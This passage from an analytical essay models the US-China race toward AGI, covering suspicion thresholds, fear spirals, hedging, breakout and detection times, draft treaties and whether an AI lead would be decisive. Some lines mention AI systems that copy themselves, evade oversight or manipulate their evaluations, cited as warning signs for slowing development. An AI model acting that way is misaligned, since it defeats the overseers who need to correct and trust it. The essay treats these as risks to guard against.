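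The model is deliberately simple, and Abraham and colleagues list many things it leaves out. They assume that AGI is certain to arrive and that the two countries have identical payoffs, have the same information and agree about the risks. They also assume that $c$ is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so the model excludes any extra danger that a second racer adds.

Assuming identical countries also leaves out the case where one is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses a model in which one state can start with a lead. Under some conditions, the leader prefers to pause because it fears a catastrophe, while the state behind prefers to race because it sees a chance to overtake. The leader would then be right to suspect that its rival wants to race. The paper also finds that the pressure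 to race is greatest when the two states are nearly level, which is worrying if Sacks was right that the American lead is only six to nine months.

### How much suspicion is too much

Abraham and colleagues don't calculate how confident a government must be in its rival before it should restrain itself, but this follows from their payoffs. A country that accelerates loses $c - g$ if its rival stays at baseline, and a country that stays at baseline loses $g$ if its rival accelerates. These are $a$ and $b$ in the earlier formula for the suspicion threshold, $a/(a+b)$, which becomes

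$$p^* = 1 - \frac{g}{c}$$

With $x = 0.2$ and $c = 40$, the threshold falls quickly as the gap between coming first and coming second grows:

| Prize gap $A - B$ | $g$ | Suspicion threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.25 |
| 120 | 36 | 0.10 |
| 140 | 42 | None (prisoner's dilemma) |

At a prize gap of 40, the United States should keep to the baseline even if it thinks China is probably racing. At 100, a government that initially saw a 50% chance that China was racing would need two clean inspections before restraint became the better choice. At 120, the analysts' estimate of one in ten is exactly at the threshold, so a slightly more worrying electricity report would justify racing. At 140, racing is better even for a government that trusts China completely.

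As in the earlier games, what Washington assumes about Beijing decides the outcome only in a trust dilemma, and there a worst-case planner always races. Making the race more dangerous doesn't change this. If $c$ were 4,000 and the prize gap were 40, the threshold would be 99.7%, and an expected-value planner would restrain on almost any evidence. A worst-case planner would still race, because it assumes that China has already created the danger by racing. This alarming result partly reflects the assumption that a second racer adds no danger of its own.

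Much therefore depends on whether the real situation resembles the last row of the table or the rows above it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. It justifies this measure on the grounds that the danger of domination is immediate, while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe, so even a near-certain one couldn't make pausing better for security. The formula may describe how some governments think, but it doesn't show that they are right.

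*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on an online forum, disputes the writer Hunter Ash's claim that a mutual halt would make sense only if the chance of an AI catastrophe were well above 50%. The essay argues that the threshold depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. If it is nine times as bad as winning is good, the expected harm of racing against a rival that has paused outweighs the expected benefit once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10%.

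The essay also points out that if both countries have really halted, neither can lose to the other, so the fear of losing is no reason to break the halt. In the RAND model, by contrast, one country still gets AGI first when both go slowly, so a country that dreads coming second is tempted to cheat. In this respect, a complete halt would be easier to keep than a slowdown.

The fear of losing still makes it harder to trust a rival. Suppose winning is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −20, and whoever builds superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing one. Two countries that race are equally likely to win. If losing is worth −1, the suspicion threshold is 55%. If losing is worth −10, the threshold drops to 18%, even though neither country is any more willing to race against a rival it knows has stopped.

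### When governments can respond to cheating

Governments also revise their choices as they go. In a second version of the RAND model, the two countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each can follow a "grim trigger" rule, staying at baseline until the other accelerates and then accelerating permanently.

Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and profits before then are the same at either pace. A country that cheats improves its chance of being first only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, so it gains 10% of $g$. But cheating also starts a permanent race, in which both countries eventually incur all of $c$. With a prize gap of 140, a country that cheats gains 4.2 and loses 40. Restraint can therefore be stable even though the same choice, made only once, would be a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI were almost certain to arrive in the next round, restraint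 would lose this advantage, which supports Aschenbrenner's expectation that agreements will be hardest to keep when superintelligence is close.

As Abraham and colleagues point out, threats of this kind work only if each country can detect cheating. Countries must also rarely mistake honesty for cheating. If each government had a 5% chance per round of wrongly concluding that its rival had cheated, the agreement would have only a 36% chance of surviving ten rounds. A government that assumes the worst is much less reliable than that, because in the first round it would already act as if its rival had cheated.

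### How fear spreads

So far both countries have known each other's payoffs. In Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model, two governments decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons, and each knows its own cost of building but not the other's. Every government would build if it were sure that its rival would, because facing an armed rival without new weapons is worse than paying for them. A few governments have such low costs that they would build whatever the rival did. The others prefer that neither side build, and build only if they think the rival is likely enough to build.

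This small group can lead many other governments to build. A government with a very low suspicion threshold will build because its rival might belong to the group. A slightly more trusting government then has to worry about both rivals in the group and rivals that build out of suspicion, so it builds too. The same reasoning then leads even more trusting governments to build.

Let $F(k)$ be the share of possible governments whose cost of building is at most $k$, and let $d$ be the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival. The fear spreads to everyone if

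$$F(k) \geq \frac{k}{d} \quad \text{for every possible cost } k$$

The ratio $k/d$ is approximately the suspicion threshold of a government with cost $k$. So the condition roughly means that at least 20% of possible governments have thresholds of 20% or less, at least 50% have thresholds of 50% or less, and so on. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is certain when this condition holds, however few governments would build regardless of what their rival does.

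An illustration with invented numbers makes this easier to follow. Suppose Washington and Beijing each know only that the other is one of many possible governments, of which 10% would race regardless. The thresholds of the other 90% are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. To begin with, the chance that the rival races is 0.10. But one-eighth of the other governments have thresholds below 0.10, so they would race too, which raises the chance to 0.21. That is above the thresholds of still more governments:

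| Step of reasoning | Thresholds from 0 to 0.8 | Thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

In the middle column, two governments that both want restraint end up racing, and each correctly predicts that the other will race. In the right-hand column, a 10% chance of meeting a determined racer isn't enough to alarm any government, so the fear doesn't spread.

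Even this more trusting group is safe only if suspicion starts low enough. If everyone began by thinking there was a 50% chance that the rival would race, the estimate would fall to 40%, then 25%, then 10%. If they began above 70%, it would climb to certainty, and worst-case planning amounts to starting at 100%.

Worst-case planners can also frighten governments that don't share their approach, because a rival can't tell them from determined racers. Suppose another 30% of possible governments have no hostile aims but always plan for the worst, so that 40% now race regardless. If the thresholds of the remaining 60% are still spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.9, the chance of racing climbs from 0.40 to 0.50, then 0.60, and eventually reaches certainty.

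Higher stakes can turn a trusting group into a fearful one. In the RAND payoffs with $x = 0.2$, suppose that possible governments put the shared cost $c$ anywhere between 24 and 120. With a prize gap of 40, their thresholds range from 0.5 to 0.9, and a few determined racers would frighten nobody. If the gap doubles to 80, the thresholds range from 0 to 0.8. They fall most for the governments least worried about catastrophe, and fear begins to spread with those governments. How far it spreads depends on how common they are, since in Baliga and Sjöström's model it stops spreading if governments with low thresholds are rare enough. Roussel and colleagues also find that a larger advantage for the winner leaves less room for a stable pause.

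One reason to doubt that fear would spread all the way in practice is that each row of the table is a step of reasoning about what the rival expects, and officials may not think that many steps ahead. If they stopped after two steps, their estimate would be 34%, which is worrying but might still allow an agreement.

Baliga and Sjöström show that talks between governments can also reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero, even if the talks bind neither side, provided that determined racers are rare enough. Every government has a motive to sound peaceful, because it wants its rival to disarm. But in their model, the fairly tough governments mostly want to match whatever the rival does, so they reveal themselves with an aggressive message that makes the rival's response predictable. Ordinary governments send a conciliatory message, and the toughest governments imitate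 them. When both sides sound conciliatory, an ordinary government holds back and accepts a small risk that the other side is lying.

This works because the fear had been spreading through the fairly tough governments, which no longer sound conciliatory. In the first illustration, suppose every government with a threshold below 0.2 identified itself, except the determined racers. Determined racers would then make up about 13% of the remaining governments. The others all have thresholds of at least 0.2, so none of them would race at that level of suspicion.

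A worst-case planner would disregard the conciliatory message, so it can't use this solution. But defenders of worst-case planning can fairly point out that Baliga and Sjöström assume being the only armed country is worth little, and that they say talking is useless if the advantage of moving first is large enough to create a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who expects AI to give a decisive advantage could accept their whole paper and still think that talking to Beijing about restraint would achieve nothing.

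### If China would race anyway

All these arguments assume that China's choice depends partly on what it expects from the United States. Defenders of assuming the worst can reply that China has its own reasons to race. Its companies want to sell better AI, and its leaders want economic growth and prestige. Roussel and colleagues report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with investments of more than $53 billion, and that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used the announcement to argue against a unilateral halt. If China will race whatever happens, American suspicion does not affect its choice, and in the RAND model the United States does better by racing too.

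This is probably the best reply to the critics, but it doesn't really defend worst-case planning, because an expected-value planner with good evidence that China was going to race would make the same choice. Alibaba's plans are also much better evidence about Alibaba than about what the Chinese government would do under an agreement, when it could order its companies to stop. Mateusz described AI in early 2025 as one of several major priorities for the Chinese Communist Party. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

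Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no country faces a rival that is certain to race no matter what, because a country's own conduct affects its rival's. They take no position on whether a country should race against such a rival. If the United States races, Beijing might conclude that it has to race too to avoid being dominated, or that mutual restraint was never possible. They are more confident that American racing would change what Beijing believes about its incentives than that it would change the incentives themselves, but the change in belief could be enough to make Beijing race. A country that holds back can also use deterrence or offers of cooperation to try to stop its rival from racing.

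The earlier payoffs of 70, 0, 60 and 30 show how much this could matter. If there is a 40% chance that China will race when the United States restrains itself, restraint is worth 42. If an American race had no effect on China, racing would be worth 48, and the United States should race. But if an American race raised the chance of a Chinese one to 90%, racing would be worth only 33. Washington should then give up on restraint only if it put the chance of China racing against a restrained United States above about 53%, rather than 25%.

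Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's answer is therefore persuasive if China is undecided about racing, and much weaker if China is already committed to it. With an 80% chance that China would race despite American restraint, restraint would be worth only 14, and the United States should race even if that made China certain to race. The United States would have to estimate how China would respond to restraint and to a race. If it raced, it might never find out whether China would have held back.

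## A middle view: limit the worst case instead of assuming it

A government that can't tell whether its rival will race may still be able to limit what the rival would gain by racing in secret. If the worst case consistent with the evidence would leave the United States behind for a while but able to recover, even a very cautious planner could accept a restraint agreement. Someone who takes this view prepares to survive the worst case without assuming it is true.

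### Hedging against a cheater

Hedging means spending money to be able to survive the worst case. After the electricity report, Washington could hedge by protecting American laboratories against theft, preparing sanctions, and keeping engineers and chips ready to resume development, while keeping the agreement. Acting as if the worst case were true would mean immediately resuming full-speed development or bombing the site. If the site turned out to be a commercial data center, a government that had hedged would have wasted some money but kept the agreement.

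Hedging adds a third option to the invented payoffs used earlier:

| | China is complying | China is cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agreement | 10 | 0 |
| Keep the agreement and hedge | 9 | 5 |
| Race | 6 | 4 |

Hedging lowers the United States' payoff by 1 if China is honest and raises it by 5 if China is cheating. Keeping the agreement with a hedge is better than racing whether China is honest or cheating, so even a worst-case planner who assumes that China is cheating would choose it. An expected-value planner would hedge only if the chance of cheating were above one in six.

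The argument depends on the 5 in the right-hand column. If hedging raised that payoff only to 3, a worst-case planner would still race. A payoff as high as 5 is reasonable only if Washington could discover a breakout and respond before China's lead became decisive.

### Detection, response and breakout

Let $B$ be the time a cheating state needs to get from the start of a secret project to a decisive lead. Let $D$ be the time its rival takes to detect the project, and $R$ the further time before the rival's response takes effect. The response might be to restart its own development and stay close behind, or to stop the project with sanctions or sabotage. The agreement is safe for the rival if

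$$D + R < B$$

Suppose that breakout takes 18 months, detection 4 and response 9. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has reliable estimates of the real ones. The response takes effect after 13 months, with 5 months to spare. Now suppose that AI systems automate much of AI research and halve the breakout time to 9 months. The response still takes effect after 13 months, which is now 4 months too late, so the agreement fails. To make the agreement safe again, Washington would have to speed up, for example by detecting the project in 2 months and responding in 6.

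A suspicious planner may like this condition because it doesn't require judging whether China wants to cheat. But the planner must still estimate how fast China could move, and overestimating $B$ could be as dangerous as trusting China too much. If Sacks is right that the United States can't verify Chinese promises, $D$ may be longer than any plausible $B$.

Averages can also mislead. If American inspectors and intelligence agencies have a 25% chance each month of discovering a secret project, they will take four months on average. But if breakout takes 18 months and a response takes nine, they have to discover the project within its first nine months, and there is a 7.5% chance that they won't. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the project exists, the chance that China is cheating and won't be caught in time is about 0.75%.

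The earlier calculation set the harm from acting on a suspicion at 2, so a 10% suspicion justified racing if the possible loss was above 20. With a 0.75% chance of a successful breakout, the loss would have to be above about 270. Good monitoring therefore makes restraint reasonable in many more cases, but someone who puts the loss at 1,000 would still favor racing.

### Preparing without an agreement

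Washington could shorten its response time without signing an agreement. Frelinger and Mueller propose something like this in their "AGI Rideout" strategy, which draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They would make the American AI industry and the systems it depends on more resilient, and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities as these evolve. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course development takes, and to keep as many long-term options as possible. They don't present the strategy as a plan to win the race or slow it down.

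*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review posted on a blog, lists hardening and dispersing infrastructure and protecting key personnel among the measures. It also describes a proposed Strategic AI Response Agency and a proposed National Intelligence Center for AI, which would monitor rivals' development.

Resilience can lengthen the time a rival needs for breakout as well as shorten the time needed to respond. A Chinese lead that would be decisive against fragile American data centers and power supplies might not be if they could survive a cyberattack. Similarly, an assured American second strike made a Soviet lead in missile numbers much less important.

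The review's main objection is that rapidly self-improving AI might leave no time to adapt. In that case, $B$ shrinks to weeks and no program of countermeasures would be fast enough. The reviewer also thinks the intelligence center contradicts Frelinger and Mueller's doubt that a state can tell when its rival is about to reach AGI. This objection is weaker, because a military usually has to build, test and deploy a new weapon, which gives spies more to find than a model that crosses a threshold inside a data center.

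Rideout can accompany a restraint agreement but doesn't include one. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another RAND essay, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance instead of threatening preventive war. The combination makes sense under the timing condition, because restraint can keep breakout slow while resilience makes the response faster.

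### Agreeing in advance when to brake

Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, has proposed a pact for countries that don't trust each other. Wagman (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two governments are unlikely to agree soon on censorship, surveillance or the military use of AI. But neither would benefit from losing control of systems that could copy themselves, evade oversight or enable a biological or cyber catastrophe.

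Wagman thinks it would be a mistake to negotiate a permanent speed limit. The two governments would instead agree on warning signs, and on which kinds of development to slow or pause when those signs appeared. Her examples include:

- rapid growth in how much AI research AI systems do by themselves;
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations;
- unusual increases in computing use;
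- development practices that make it harder for people to see what the systems are doing.

The brakes would apply before a model had the dangerous capability, because by then it might be too late.

She accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants to make detection likely enough, and the penalty large enough, that each government finds it better to comply. Suppose that a country gains 10 if it cheats successfully and loses 15 if it is caught. Complying is then better if the chance of getting caught is above 40%. But if successful cheating brings a decisive advantage worth 1,000, the chance has to be above 98.5%. So penalties could work well against cheating for a modest gain, but a pact that had to prevent a decisive breakout would also need to catch the cheater while the victim is still strong enough to impose the penalty.

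That may be difficult if the brakes apply late. Automated AI research, one of Wagman's warning signs, also halved the breakout time in the example. Two countries that paused only after this sign became strong would both have systems that could help them restart quickly. Braking earlier would leave more time to catch a cheater, but leaders would have to accept the drawbacks of a pause while the danger still seemed remote.

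### A treaty that lengthens breakout

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause a catastrophe. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The halt would begin before AI can automate AI research, because that automation would make breakout much faster.

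The draft limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It bans training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. The upper limit is below the roughly $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025.

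A secret project would also have trouble getting chips. Countries would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. An H100 performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second, so 16 of them running at half that speed would need about four years to reach even the $10^{24}$ limit. To get there faster, a cheater would have to hide far more chips or take them from monitored facilities, where inspectors would notice.

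Better algorithms would gradually make these limits less effective, because the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and only 14 in six, few enough to escape monitoring. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think the breakout time would otherwise keep shrinking.

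Other provisions speed up detection and response. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), either country could request an inspection at short notice, and a government would have five days to answer an inquiry about a possible violation. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, during which the other parties could take steps to ensure that it didn't keep the capacity to build superintelligence. If the response takes nine months, the notice period is long enough to deal with a country that follows this procedure, but it doesn't help against one that cheats first.

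Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that their treaty would still leave too little time to respond to a cheater, because it lets countries keep their chips. If countries decommissioned existing chips and the factories that supply them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild, so a 13-month response would easily be fast enough. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and they rely on verification and enforcement to make up for the shorter time a cheater would need. They also say that governments don't yet have the political will for either version.

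### When a reserve looks like a breakout

A country that wants to respond quickly has to keep some capacity to resume development, but it could use the same capacity to cheat. Suppose both countries keep expert teams and idle chips ready, which cuts the response time from 9 months to 3. The same teams and chips might also cut the breakout time from 18 months to 9. If detection still takes 4 months, the response takes effect after 7, leaving 2 months to spare instead of 5. The reserves would then make both countries less safe, because they shorten breakout by 9 months and the response by only 6.

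Each government might then enlarge its reserve to regain the lost margin, which would recreate the security dilemma. The best solution is probably to keep the reserve where the other side can watch it. If the idle chips are in monitored buildings, a country has to expel or deceive the inspectors before it can use them. Expelling the inspectors would reveal the attempt almost immediately, cutting detection time from 4 months to nearly zero. The response would then come 6 months before breakout, a better margin than with no reserve at all. Inspectors can't monitor knowledge in the same way, but experts still need chips to train a frontier model.

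Hardening raises a similar problem. The anonymous review of Rideout warns that Beijing might interpret hardened American infrastructure as preparation for a breakout. That interpretation could be reasonable, because a data center that could survive an unprovoked Chinese cyberattack could also survive one meant to stop an American breakout, making China's response slower or less effective. Protecting hospitals and the civilian power grid would be less threatening, since it would do little to help the United States build superintelligence sooner. A government that wants its hedge to look defensive should fund those protections first.

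### Who keeps the lead

As Wagman describes it, Dario Amodei's September proposal to "pace the frontier" had three levels: action inside the leading companies, where independent evaluators would work; coordination among companies and governments; and global cooperation that included China. The evaluators could help reveal what an American company was doing, but Wagman notes that they wouldn't tell Washington what was happening in a Chinese laboratory.

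American companies could slow down without China and keep their lead for a short time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A longer slowdown would need China's participation, and if both countries slowed equally, the United States would stay ahead. Sacks said China had already rejected a slowdown.

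Apart from prestige, China would have a security reason to reject a pause that preserved the American lead. Suppose China would need 18 months to break out, while the United States, which is 6 months ahead, would need only 12. If each side takes 4 months to detect cheating and another 9 to respond, the United States could respond to Chinese cheating with 5 months to spare, but China's response to American cheating would come a month too late.

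A fixed ceiling on capability could solve this, because China could catch up until both countries reached the ceiling. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their treaty. Washington might then be the one to object, since it would have to give up an advantage that Aschenbrenner and Sacks both consider essential. But if the lead is only six to nine months, it may be worth less than a stable agreement.

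In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China won't accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to obtain a mutual one. The most obvious thing to throttle is China's access to advanced chips. Even if Beijing would rather compete freely than pause, it might prefer a pause to competing without American chips.

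This could work if Washington made clear that it would remove the restrictions in return for restraint. Otherwise Beijing might reasonably conclude that the United States meant to hold China back whatever China did. In November, President Trump suggested that the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That offer depends on the age of the chips and gives China no reason to slow down.

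The threat may also weaken with time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could buy under license, because it was trying to build its own supply. He also thought China was probably many years behind, so the threat might still work for now (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

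### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have so far agreed to talk about AI risks and to keep humans in charge of some military decisions. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). Trump and Xi went somewhat further in September 2026, agreeing to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

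On November 10, Bessent said that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance this dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

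When the presidents met on November 19, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, which would extend the 2024 principle beyond nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on guardrails, but Bessent's account gives that claim little support. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the new dialogue in Shenzhen.

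These agreements would do little to satisfy the timing condition. The incident channel might help officials resolve a false alarm before they abandoned a future treaty, and sharing test methods might make models safer. But neither would reveal a hidden training run, and a promise about military operations wouldn't limit how quickly a country can develop AI. Bessent said the military agreement wouldn't affect competition for AI supremacy, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

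As part of MIRI's path toward its treaty, the two countries would set up secure channels between senior officials, disclose information about their most powerful systems, and notify each other before major training runs. They would then negotiate limits on training. Advance notice would be a useful next step, because analysts could focus on electricity use that the declared runs didn't explain.

Disputes over chips could stop the talks before they get that far. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the U.S. Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centers in other countries. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Trump's party had just lost control of both houses of Congress, which may make it harder for him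 to keep his promises. He and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

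## Would a lead in advanced AI be decisive?

If a lead in AI tends to fade, governments can misjudge a rival's lead without disastrous results, much as they could misjudge the number of Soviet missiles. If China secretly got a year ahead during an agreement to restrain AI development, American companies could copy its methods and catch up. Assuming the worst about a rival makes much more sense if the lead would last.

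A lead could become decisive in three main ways. AI systems that improve AI could widen a small gap before anyone else reacted. A country that used AI to get richer could spend the money on more AI, and get richer still. Or AI could help a country disarm a nuclear rival. The United States and China can each destroy the other's cities with nuclear weapons, so the first two might not be enough for domination without the third.

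### How fast AI could improve itself

"Takeoff" is the usual word for the progress from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes a fast takeoff, lasting hours to weeks, from a slow one, lasting months to years. The first country to go through a fast takeoff would be far more advanced than any other. During a slow takeoff, several projects could advance at the same time, and possibly none would get far ahead.

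How much a one-month lead matters depends heavily on how long takeoff lasts. If takeoff lasted two weeks, the leader would finish before its rival began. If it lasted two years at an even pace, the leader would be only about 4% of the way through when its rival began.

Delaney expects language models to take off slowly, if at all. Many people who took a fast takeoff seriously in the early 2010s were imagining AI built from explicit rules, which could have improved itself without the long training runs that language models need. This argument is reasonable, although an AI system that discovered a much more efficient way to train would shorten those runs. Delaney also thinks a rival would probably have time to notice a takeoff and respond. A big algorithmic breakthrough could still catch the rival off guard, but Delaney would find that surprising given how steady progress has been.

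The follower could also steal the leader's work. Delaney points out that if spies can still copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well into an intelligence explosion, a large lead may never develop. The poor security at American laboratories that worries Aschenbrenner would keep the United States from holding a decisive lead for long, and good American espionage would keep China from doing so.

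A country that steals an AI model still needs chips to run it. If the leader can run ten times as many copies of the same model, it can do far more research, so theft would let a rival match the leader's model but not its amount of research. Delaney raises this as a problem for China, which has less computing power. It is somewhat reassuring for an American planner, because a secret Chinese project would have to protect its model from the United States, which could make more use of it.

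### An economic model of a lasting lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models two competing economies to see whether one's early lead in AI would fade or grow. It tracks four gaps between the leader and the follower: the quality of their AI technology, how widely they deploy it, how much hardware they have for running it, and how much ordinary capital, such as factories, they have. The leader starts with a temporary advantage. After that advantage ends, the gaps either shrink or keep growing on their own.

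In the simplest version, hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly, so only the technology gap $x$ and the deployment gap $z$ matter. Once the head start is over, they change each year by

$$\dot{x} = \lambda_x x + \beta z, \qquad \dot{z} = \rho x + \lambda_z z$$

A negative $\lambda$ means that a gap tends to shrink, for example because the follower imitates the leader. At $\lambda_x = -0.14$, the technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. The other two terms work against this. The leader learns from using its AI, which improves the technology ($\beta$), and better technology leads to wider use ($\rho$). The gaps close if

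$$\lambda_x + \lambda_z < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda_x \lambda_z > \beta\rho$$

Suppose the two gaps are equal and would each shrink by 20% a year without feedback. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, feedback adds back 10%, and the lead shrinks by 10% a year. If they are both 0.3, feedback adds 30%, and the lead grows by 10% a year even though the follower is good at copying. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

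If $\lambda_x$ is positive, the technology gap grows by itself, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion. In this simple version of the model, such growth always leads to divergence because Sytsma assumes that $\lambda_z$ is negative.

A shortage of chips or data centers slows the leader at first, because it can't use all the AI it wants. But the leader can spend its extra income on hardware, which allows more deployment, more learning and more income. If it reinvests enough, the shortage hurts the follower more than the leader. Slow investment in other kinds of capital mostly delays the divergence between leader and follower.

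Nobody knows the values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and simulated 20 years of competition 4,000 times. The runs covered four lengths of head start, with either fast or slow capital adjustment. In 21% of runs, the lead faded. In another 28%, it grew, but so slowly that the leader's income after 20 years was on average 1.3 times the follower's. In the remaining 51%, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower, which would require its economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

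| Head start | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The length of the head start hardly affected how often the lead faded, which was in 20% to 24% of runs in every group. A longer head start mainly made a growing lead more extreme. If the model is roughly right, a two-year lead can be temporary and a three-month lead permanent, depending on how strong the feedback is, so officials can't judge the danger from the length of the lead alone.

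The 51% depends on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose, so it is not an estimate of how likely dominance is. Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which gave about five-eighths of the runs self-reinforcing technology. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Hardware reinvestment accounted for 80 of the others, and the development flywheel for 2. A hundredfold gap appeared in roughly 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing technology and in about 5% of the rest. Someone who accepts the other ranges but sees only a 10% chance that AI progress will be self-reinforcing would lower the 51% to about 13%.

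The upper limit of 0.50 is also partly a guess. Sytsma assumes that automation makes software progress four times faster, that half of that progress matters for overall technology, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage remains after rivals copy the technology. If only a tenth remained, the limit would be about 0.2, and technology would be self-reinforcing in about 40% of runs.

### Could the follower recover?

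The leader took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap in the runs with self-reinforcing technology where this happened. The other runs took longer. This weakens the argument that warning would come too late, at least for the economic route, because no country could hide an economy growing that much faster than everyone else's.

But a visible warning may still come too late. Sytsma tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. One policy, "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures to slow the growth of the leader's hardware. Another, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

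| Follower's policy | Self-reinforcing technology | No self-reinforcing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years in the left-hand column and 6.9 years in the right-hand one. Acting earlier helped, but still prevented only about 25% of the hundredfold gaps that involved self-reinforcing technology. The right-hand column is less certain because it covers only about 80 runs.

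Only a follower that controls something the leader needs can use these policies. If China got ahead while still depending on American chips, Washington could try to catch up by denying it those chips, but it would mostly lose that option if China had chips of its own.

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labor perfectly, so a shortage of workers never limits production. The economies can still diverge without this assumption, which mostly affects how quickly they do so. The model also assumes that AI stays safely under its owners' control, so the leader cannot wreck its own economy by moving too fast. It leaves out alliances and holds the rate of imitation constant. If copying became easier as the gap widened, a lead that grows forever in the model might level off at a very large size.

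Even a hundredfold gap wouldn't automatically let the leader give orders to the follower. Sytsma takes no position on whether economic dominance would become political or military dominance.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed what a country needs to defend itself. Before them, its defense depended heavily on its wealth and the size of its army, but a country that can destroy a few of its attacker's cities no longer needs to match the attacker in either. He gives the example of North Korea, which the United States can't safely invade even though North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population. So an enormous economic lead wouldn't let the United States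 conquer China, or China conquer the United States, unless the country in the lead could also prevent nuclear retaliation.

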